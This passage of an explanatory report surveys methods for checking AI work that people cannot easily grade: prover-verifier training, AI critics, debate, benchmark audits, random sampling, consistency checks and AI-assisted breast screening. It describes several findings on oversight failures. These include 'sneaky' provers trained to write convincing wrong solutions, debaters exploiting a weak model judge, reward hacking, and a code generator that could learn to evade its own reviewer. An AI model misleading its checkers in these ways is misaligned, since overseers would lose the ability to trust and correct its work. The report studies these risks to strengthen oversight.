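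*Physical experiments* can test a prediction even if no one knows how the model reached it. If a model proposes a new battery material, a laboratory can make it and measure how much charge it holds. But few people have the equipment, and the measurements cover only the conditions tested. A battery that works well for 100 charges may fail after 1,000. A correct prediction also doesn't prove the model's explanation, because a wrong theory can still predict some results.

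### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Most AI answers come with ordinary written reasoning instead of a formal proof or a test. Developers can try to make that reasoning easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers.

Researchers trained a small model, the *verifier*, to predict whether a solution was correct. Larger models, the *provers*, learned to write solutions that the verifier would rate as likely to be correct. A "helpful" prover was rewarded when such a solution was correct, and a "sneaky" prover when it was wrong. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions from both provers and repeated the process over several rounds. The verifier became harder to fool, so the helpful prover had to write solutions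 that passed a stricter check.

The researchers also asked people to judge solutions in a short time. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the prover was not trained on their judgements. When the researchers instead trained a model only to reach the right answer, its solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them as before that training. Wen and colleagues had found that rewarding a model for correct answers made its remaining errors less misleading, so the effect of such training seems to vary with the task.

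The helpful prover, trained to produce checkable solutions, gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". It could be worth accepting where someone will check the solutions, but a user who would defer to the system anyway is better off with the more accurate one.

The sneaky prover's solutions became more convincing to both people and the verifier, so the same training can produce a model that is better at misleading people. A user who sees only a clear solution can't tell which kind of prover wrote it. The method also needs known answers for training, and the experiment does not show that it would work on problems no person can solve.

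Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day extended this work in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), where the verifier can question one or more provers over several turns. They compared procedures in theory, then tested them on a small problem about networks and on finding bugs in code. Models played every role, so the tests do not show whether people would judge the answers better.

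## Can AI critics and debates help a person judge a stronger system?

When a person has to judge an answer by its written reasoning, a second AI system can help by pointing out where that reasoning may be wrong. The person then checks a few specific objections instead of the whole answer.

### How an AI critic works

An *AI critic* is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer and reports them to a judge. Suppose an AI system writes a 40-page cost estimate for a bridge and counts some of the steel twice. An engineer working alone might need a day to find the mistake. The critic lists possible faults, including two lines on page 31 that seem to cover the same steel. The engineer can compare those lines in a few minutes, then correct the estimate or dismiss the objection.

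Critics also report faults that don't exist. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. One critic reports anything that might be wrong, while another reports only faults that look certain. The person corrects every wrong answer the critic objects to, but makes a right answer wrong whenever they believe a reported fault that doesn't exist.

| | Eager critic | Cautious critic |
|---|---|---|
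| Wrong answers it objects to, out of 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Right answers it objects to, out of 900 | 180 | 10 |
| Final score if the person believes every objection | 800 | 930 |
| Final score if the person dismisses 90% of invented faults | 962 | 939 |

Accepting every answer would score 900, so the eager critic does harm if the person believes everything it reports. It is still the better of the two critics for someone who can recognize most invented faults.

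### From summaries to code review

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries of short texts. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead. But the models could recognize some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaws, and a person can't check an objection that the critic doesn't state.

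OpenAI applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, a model it described in 2024. To train it, Nat McAleese and colleagues paid people to insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as a reviewer would. On programs with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases.

The researchers could adjust CriticGPT to report more faults, but it then also invented more. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and they reported fewer invented ones. In this experiment, people were worse than the critic at finding bugs but still helped by dismissing some of its mistakes.

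A critic can also be right that an answer is wrong but name the wrong fault. A person who checks that fault will find nothing and may accept the answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for testing whether a critic can find the actual fault as well as tell that an answer is wrong. It covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the language Lojban, and in most of it experts have marked where a flawed solution goes wrong or explained why. One part contains arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about its errors. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 varied widely in how well they found the errors that experts had identified. Another model graded most of these results, so some of the grades may be wrong.

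In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Maja Trębacz reports that OpenAI now uses an AI critic to review every pull request in its internal repositories. Giving the model access to the whole repository, instead of only the changed lines, made its reviews much better. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the model's comments were positive.

Trębacz's rule for when the model should comment weighs the harm a comment may prevent against the trouble it may cause. Let *p* be the chance that the comment is right, *B* the cost of leaving the bug in, *V* the cost of checking the comment, and *H* the cost of acting on a false one. The comment is worthwhile if

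*p* × *B* > *V* + (1 − *p*) × *H*.

Suppose a missed bug means 20 hours of extra work later, checking a critic's comment takes one hour, and acting on a false comment wastes two more. A comment with a 20% chance of being right is worth making, because on average it saves 4 hours and uses 2.6. At 10% it isn't, because it saves 2 hours and uses 2.8. A company should therefore accept more false alarms in code that controls payments, where a missed bug does more harm, than in code that draws a logo.

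The positive reactions do not show how many bugs the model misses, and developers can misjudge its comments. Trębacz says she sometimes thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate comments struggled when the code was not theirs. She also sees developers starting to treat the model's approval as proof that code is safe. OpenAI monitors how many problems get through, and she describes this as a minor problem so far but gives no figure.

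### How a debate works

An objection may be hard to judge, and the model that wrote the answer may have a good reply. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI.

Suppose someone who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol medicine, asks whether they can drink grapefruit juice every morning. One debater says yes, because the juice is an ordinary food and the dose is low. The second says no, because grapefruit blocks an enzyme that breaks simvastatin down, so more of the drug reaches the blood and may damage muscle. The first debater replies that this happens with some cholesterol medicines but not with simvastatin. The second debater answers that the leaflet in the simvastatin packet includes an instruction to avoid grapefruit juice.

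The patient can now settle this point by reading the leaflet, without knowing anything about enzymes. A single adviser arguing for the juice could have left the leaflet out, but in a debate that doesn't help, because the opponent wins by mentioning it.

The first debater may then claim that the leaflet is out of date, in which case the patient needs another source. Debate works well only if the argument eventually reaches something the judge can check. It also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a premise that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) takes from the original proposal.

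### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues proved that, when both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. A *polynomial-time* judge does work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. *PSPACE* is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if it takes an extremely long time.

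A board game shows why this is possible. Suppose we want to know whether the first player can always win a game that lasts 40 moves, with ten choices at each move. There are 10⁴⁰ possible games, far too many to examine. But if one debater plays for each side and both play perfectly, the judge has to look at only one game, because the first player wins it exactly when they can always win. Similarly, in a debate about a complicated answer, each side picks the branch of the argument where the other is weakest, and the judge checks only the end of that branch.

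By comparison, a judge who receives a single written certificate can decide problems in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem assumes that both debaters find the best possible arguments, which could take more computing power than anyone has. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes at the last step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the second assumption in a related setting, where a person questions a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Such mistakes add up over several checks.

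### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater may also be able to make an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as *obfuscated arguments*, in 2020.

A computer can quickly show that the product of two very large prime numbers is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false but can't tell which. If it challenges one at random, it will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000, and the judge will see it fail to back up its objection.

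In this case the judge could run the quick test. But there is usually no quick test for a long argument about economic policy or reactor safety. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the faulty step.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) respond by changing the opponent's task. One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The opponent, the *estimator*, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover can then dispute one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

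Suppose the estimator gives each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% probability of being true. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. The prover would have to show where the estimates are wrong, but it doesn't know which claim is false either. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater in this procedure needs only about as much computing power as its opponent.

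The most important assumption is that a true answer has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. A correct argument with 1,000 steps that all have to hold would also come out at 37%. An argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence is more likely to be stable. The theorem does not establish how many real questions have stable arguments or how well people would judge such a debate.

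### Experiments with human judges

Michael and colleagues tested debate with 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the debaters could read. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that software confirmed were in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

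Debates between people led to more correct decisions than advice from a human adviser, and the sessions were about a third shorter. In 52% of the mistakes made with a human adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the mistakes made after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

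In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters improved judges' accuracy. They used similar stories and confirmed quotations, but generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. People who have read the stories answer about 89% of such questions correctly, and the human judges did nearly as well. Letting judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

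Newer experiments have used real-world questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using Claude Opus 4.5 to generate the arguments.

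| Experiment | Right before or without help | Right after debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden stories, human debaters | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories, AI debaters | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% (debate), 61.4% (adviser) | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 41.3% (debate), 51.3% (adviser) | 57.6% | 48.8% |

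The gains are largest where the judge could not read the text and a debater can help just by quoting the right sentence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without confirmed quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. A system that reasons better than people may base its argument on steps that no quotation can settle. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, where raters could look things up themselves, seeing arguments for opposite verdicts did not help.

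The newest result is weaker than its title suggests. Judging from the percentages, 92 people judged a debate and then answered the same question again. Their final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. They had started below 50%, partly because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. If the debate had only led them to guess at random, their score would still have risen to about 50%. The people with a single adviser started at 51.3%, so random guessing would not have raised their score. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

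Other results from these participants are more encouraging. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's decisions and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also informative in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right.

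All four experiments compare debate with an adviser who is wrong half of the time. That is a demanding test of whether people can resist a bad argument, but accepting everything the adviser said would score only 50%. The systems in this report are right much more often. A judge who is right 88% of the time, whichever side is correct, does worse than someone who accepts every answer from a system that is 95% accurate. Recchia and colleagues let the model argue for its own answer, and people still did worse than if they had accepted every answer. Human judges using debate have yet to beat that baseline with a system that is usually right.

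### Models in the judge's place

Researchers often replace the human judge with a weaker model, because it is cheaper and can judge thousands of debates. These experiments show whether a debate gives the model useful information, but not whether people would use that information the same way.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models in every role, with a weaker model as the judge. They tested nine tasks, with 128 questions each, in subjects including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate gave better results than a single adviser on every task. It also gave better results than the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but on the other tasks this advantage was small or absent.

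The researchers also let a model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. When the judge heard only from that model, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. Whether this is better than simply accepting the model's answer depends on how often the model chooses correctly.

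Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among Carro and colleagues' own model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew the statements from training, so they had little to learn from a debate.

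Debate may be more useful for training models than for checking individual answers, because a model gains less from a false claim when an opponent can challenge it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker model judge improved mathematical accuracy but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

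### Whether true arguments win

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI changes people's minds. Across them, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

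The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote about 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

The total number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

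These conversations had no opponent to point out false claims, so they resemble a single adviser more than a debate. The policy proposals also had no ground truth, so a change of opinion was neither right nor wrong. The results therefore leave open whether lies beat the truth when both sides have equally capable advocates, but they show that people cannot be expected to notice false claims unaided. They also show that a debate without length limits could favour whichever side makes more claims, because an honest debater may need several sentences to refute a one-sentence falsehood. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per turn, which prevents one side from simply writing more.

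*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure, AI systems were not measurably better at persuading them of true answers than of false ones. People who consult a stronger system are usually unsure. The systems were relatively less successful at arguing for a false answer when people were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

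By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. When the judge heard from only one adviser, a more persuasive adviser made the judge less accurate. The judge in these comparisons was a model, and both debaters had to use quotations it could trust. Together, these findings suggest that debate favors the right answer when an opponent can point to evidence the judge can check. They give little reason to expect the same advantage without such evidence.

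### When the critic shares the author's blind spots

A critic is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the system gets 10% of its answers wrong, and the critic misses 20% of errors in general. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the kinds of mistakes the system makes, 2% of all answers will be wrong without any warning. If the critic has learned the same misconceptions and misses 70% of this system's errors, the figure is 7%. In both cases, the person sees an answer without objections.

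OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are part of the same model, Codex. Trębacz warns that the model could come to write code in ways the reviewer does not catch, and says that OpenAI tests whether the reviewer remains effective. A debate between two copies of one model has a similar weakness. If both copies believe the same falsehood, the copy assigned to defend the truth may not know the best argument for it.

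Using a different company's model should help, but perhaps less than people would hope. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

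Carro and colleagues had such models judge and discuss answers in panels of three or seven, and gave some of the judges false beliefs. In three-member panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models reversed this pattern, but their members also had different invented personalities, so the gain may not have come from using different models. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

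To test whether a critic shares blind spots with the model it checks, a company can give the critic answers whose errors were found another way, such as a program that failed in use. Bugs inserted on purpose are easier to collect, but a critic may catch those and still miss the mistakes that a similar model makes naturally.

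## How can an error rate be measured when no person can grade the answers?

Developers usually measure an AI system's error rate with a *benchmark*, a set of tasks that comes with an answer key or automatic tests. People write the key, and their mistakes matter more as the system makes fewer.

### When the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take a researcher hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check these flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), all models'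 scores rose, while their ranking stayed broadly the same.

Errors in an answer key distort a strong system's score most. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, and no system gives the same wrong answers. A system that is right 60% of the time has about 430 answers marked wrong, of which 30 are actually right. A system that is right 99% of the time has about 60 marked wrong, of which about 50 are actually right, so its apparent error rate is 6% instead of 1%.

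Tests for computer programs can be faulty too. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a reported problem in a real program, and its change must pass tests it can't see. Three software engineers had reviewed each of the 500 tasks before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

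Most of these tests rejected correct work. In one task, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one fault in a program, but the tests also required fixes for two others.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. The 82 tasks it represents make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. But some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks, and in one case its reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the task description left out.

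OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken tasks, while software engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks are broken ones that the model passed.

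Loose tests are easy to overlook in an audit that starts from a model's failures. A wrong answer that matches a wrong answer key is marked correct, so nobody has a reason to check it.

### Checking a random sample

A company has no answer key for most of the questions its customers ask, but it can choose some answers at random and have experts spend days checking each one. Checking every answer this way would be far too expensive.

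Suppose experts check *n* answers and find no errors. As with comprehension audits, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the system's true error rate. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives a 95% upper limit of about

3 / *n*.

A sample of 300 answers without errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1%, because if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size would have no errors. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 answers without errors.

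This assumes that the experts notice every error. If they notice only a share *s*, the limit becomes

3 / (*n* × *s*).

The table gives the limit for a sample of 300 answers, including samples in which the experts do find errors.

| Errors noticed in 300 answers | Upper limit if experts notice every error | Upper limit if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.1% |

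In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned a chatbot corrected 37.5% of its errors. At that rate, finding no errors in 300 answers would put an upper limit of 2.7% on the error rate. If no expert can detect a certain kind of error, its *s* is zero and no sample is large enough to put a limit on how often it occurs.

The limit also applies only to the system and mix of questions the company sampled. If 1% of the questions concern drug doses for children, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. A company that worries about those answers has to sample them separately.

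Companies can test a combination of AI and human reviewers in a similar way. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first choose a rule for which cases go to people, picking the cheapest one that reaches a required accuracy. They then test that rule, unchanged, on new cases, in case it only happened to suit the old ones. They tried this with 16 AI agents and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

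Two of the agents were almost equally accurate without human help, at 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5. Reaching 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An accuracy score alone would not have shown an employer this difference. But the test requires the ground truth for every case, so it can't replace experts who can grade a sample.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

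To estimate *s*, an auditor can mix answers with known errors into the experts' work without telling them which ones. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the experts catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the estimate of *s* is 50%. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 66%. A cautious auditor would use 34%, which raises the limit for 300 clean answers from 2% to 2.9%.

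Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Someone who changes a number in a correct answer may forget to change the sentence that depends on it, whereas a system's own mistake usually fits the rest of its argument. People can also plant only the errors they think of. Training on human ratings may make real errors even harder to spot by leaving the system with those that people tend to miss, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. If experts catch 80% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones, the auditor will report a limit of 1.25% when it should be 5%.

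As when testing an AI critic, an auditor can instead use mistakes the system made on questions that a formal proof, a calculation or a later event has settled. However, these questions may differ from the ones that nobody can settle, and experts may find errors in the system's answers to them easier to recognize.

### Looking for contradictions

People can prove that some answers are wrong without knowing the right ones. Suppose a forecasting system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Argentina can't win without getting through, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops such consistency checks for systems that outperform people.

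Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. It rates each position from −1, a loss, to 1, a win. When a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring it changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, these changes shifted the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another test, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning a position from a master-level game. After Black played the move Leela recommended, Leela's estimate of Black's chance fell to 0%.

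Serious contradictions were rare, but Fluri and colleagues found more by using a program that repeatedly altered positions to increase the disagreement. The program found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.

They also tested language models' forecasts of events that hadn't happened yet. The table shows how often the forecasts strongly contradicted each other (by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). For the last column, they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

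| What should hold | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| A reworded question gets the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Totals and records move only in the possible direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

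*Bayes' rule* says that the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens equals the chance of B times the chance of A if B happens. Newer models may well contradict themselves less, but the result in the last column should matter for longer. The instruction fixed the contradictions it targeted without making the other forecasts more consistent. Similarly, a developer who trains a system to pass known checks may remove the contradictions that revealed its errors but leave many of the errors in place.

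Contradictions give a lower limit on the error rate, whereas a clean random sample gives an upper limit. If 60 of 1,000 pairs of yes-or-no answers contradict each other, at least 60 of the 2,000 answers (3%) are wrong. If there are no contradictions, the lower limit is zero, but all the answers may still be wrong, because wrong answers can be consistent with each other.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They measured a contradiction by the profit a bettor could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A bet against either party costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if that party doesn't win. Betting against both costs 80 cents and pays at least a dollar whoever wins, so the bettor makes at least 20 cents.

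The researchers applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models and compared the results with each forecaster's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better. A check on conditional probabilities (the chance of one event if another happens) tracked accuracy well, with a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the check on opposite events, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate on the news questions.

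Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy may exist because stronger models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues used some of the checks to adjust one model's forecasts, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. A system that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks, but its answers would provide no useful information.

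Newer papers apply the idea beyond forecasts. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) generates tests from a collection of facts, such as checking that a model doesn't both accept and deny that a golden retriever is a dog. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes measuring a model's credibility by how consistently it answers across contexts. This could show how firmly the model holds a belief, but not whether the belief is true.

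### Asking specialists to rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can find the right answer, but each can rule out some wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to calculate a system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

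Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer has a specialist. For every question, the organizers choose one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's answer is right. A "yes" reveals the ground truth. A "no" rules out one wrong answer, and because the choice was random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out. The organizers then count how often the system chose the excluded answer. If that share is *m*, its accuracy is

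1 − (*K* − 1) × *m*.

Suppose each question has four options, and on 5% of questions the system picks the option the specialist excluded. When the system is wrong, the specialist has a one-in-three chance of excluding the option it chose. The system is therefore wrong about three times as often as it picks the excluded option, or 15% of the time, so its accuracy is 85%.

Ruling out an option gives less information than knowing the answer, so the organizers need 1 + (*K* − 2) / *A* times as many judgements for the same precision, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the system's accuracy. They need about 3.4 times as many with four options and 85% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

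Yin and colleagues tested the method with small OpenAI models on questions that already had answer keys. The table compares accuracy measured with the full key to two estimates, each averaged over three runs. One estimate uses only excluded options, and the other also uses a limited number of known answers.

| Questions | Full answer key | Excluded options only | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
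| Professional and academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| Mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The estimates from excluded options were two to four percentage points off. The combined estimate was within one point of the accuracy measured with the full answer key, except on GPQA, which has few questions. The method was less accurate when a model had to sort Japanese company reports into 16 industries. In the smaller version of that test, accuracy was 19.4% when measured with known answers and 10.8% when estimated from excluded options.

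The researchers produced the "specialist" judgements from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but can't show how people would perform. The formula multiplies specialists' mistakes as well as the system's. If 1% of the exclusions in the four-option example rule out the right answer, the share *m* rises from 5% to 5.8%, and the estimated accuracy falls from 85% to 82.6%.

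Specialists who skip difficult questions could cause a larger error in the other direction. A strong system's wrong answers are often plausible, so specialists may hesitate to rule them out. If they rule out the system's wrong choice only one time in ten instead of one in three, *m* falls to 1.5%, and a system that is 85% accurate appears to be 95.5% accurate. The organizers therefore have to insist on a judgement for every question, or at least record how many the specialists skip.

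The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest it could help engineers trace a fault in a large service, because each team can say whether the fault comes from its own component. The method is harder to apply to an essay or a new mathematical theory, where nobody can list the alternatives in advance.

### Waiting for the outcome

People can score a system's forecasts without being able to forecast as well themselves, because the outcomes eventually become known. A forecast of 80% earns a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence of skill, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Over hundreds of questions, a good forecaster should average clearly below the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%.

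The main drawback is the delay. Paleka and colleagues published a set of 3,000 consistency checks built on questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone can use them now to test a system for contradictions, but the system's accuracy will remain unknown until the questions resolve, and by then its developer may have replaced it several times. Questions about the past give an immediate score, but the outcomes may be in the model's training data.

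A compromise is to ask about events in the few months after the model's training data ends, as Paleka and colleagues did in their main experiments. The results show whether the model forecasts well over that period. They are weaker evidence about a ten-year forecast of electricity demand, which depends on slower changes such as new industries and new kinds of heating.

Some predictions can't be checked because acting on them prevents anyone from observing the outcome. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts whether a suspect will commit another crime. If the court keeps the suspect in jail because of the prediction, nobody can find out whether it was right. A forecast can also change the outcome it describes. If a system predicts a power shortage and the utility builds a new station in time, the shortage never comes, and the warning counts as an error even though it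 was useful.

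## What can be asked of a professional who signs off a better machine's work?

Many professionals are responsible for decisions that an AI system helped them make, even if the system is more accurate than they are. The best evidence on how they perform comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a later illness often reveals whether a decision was right.

### Breast screening with AI

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers the radiologists found.

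The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

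| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

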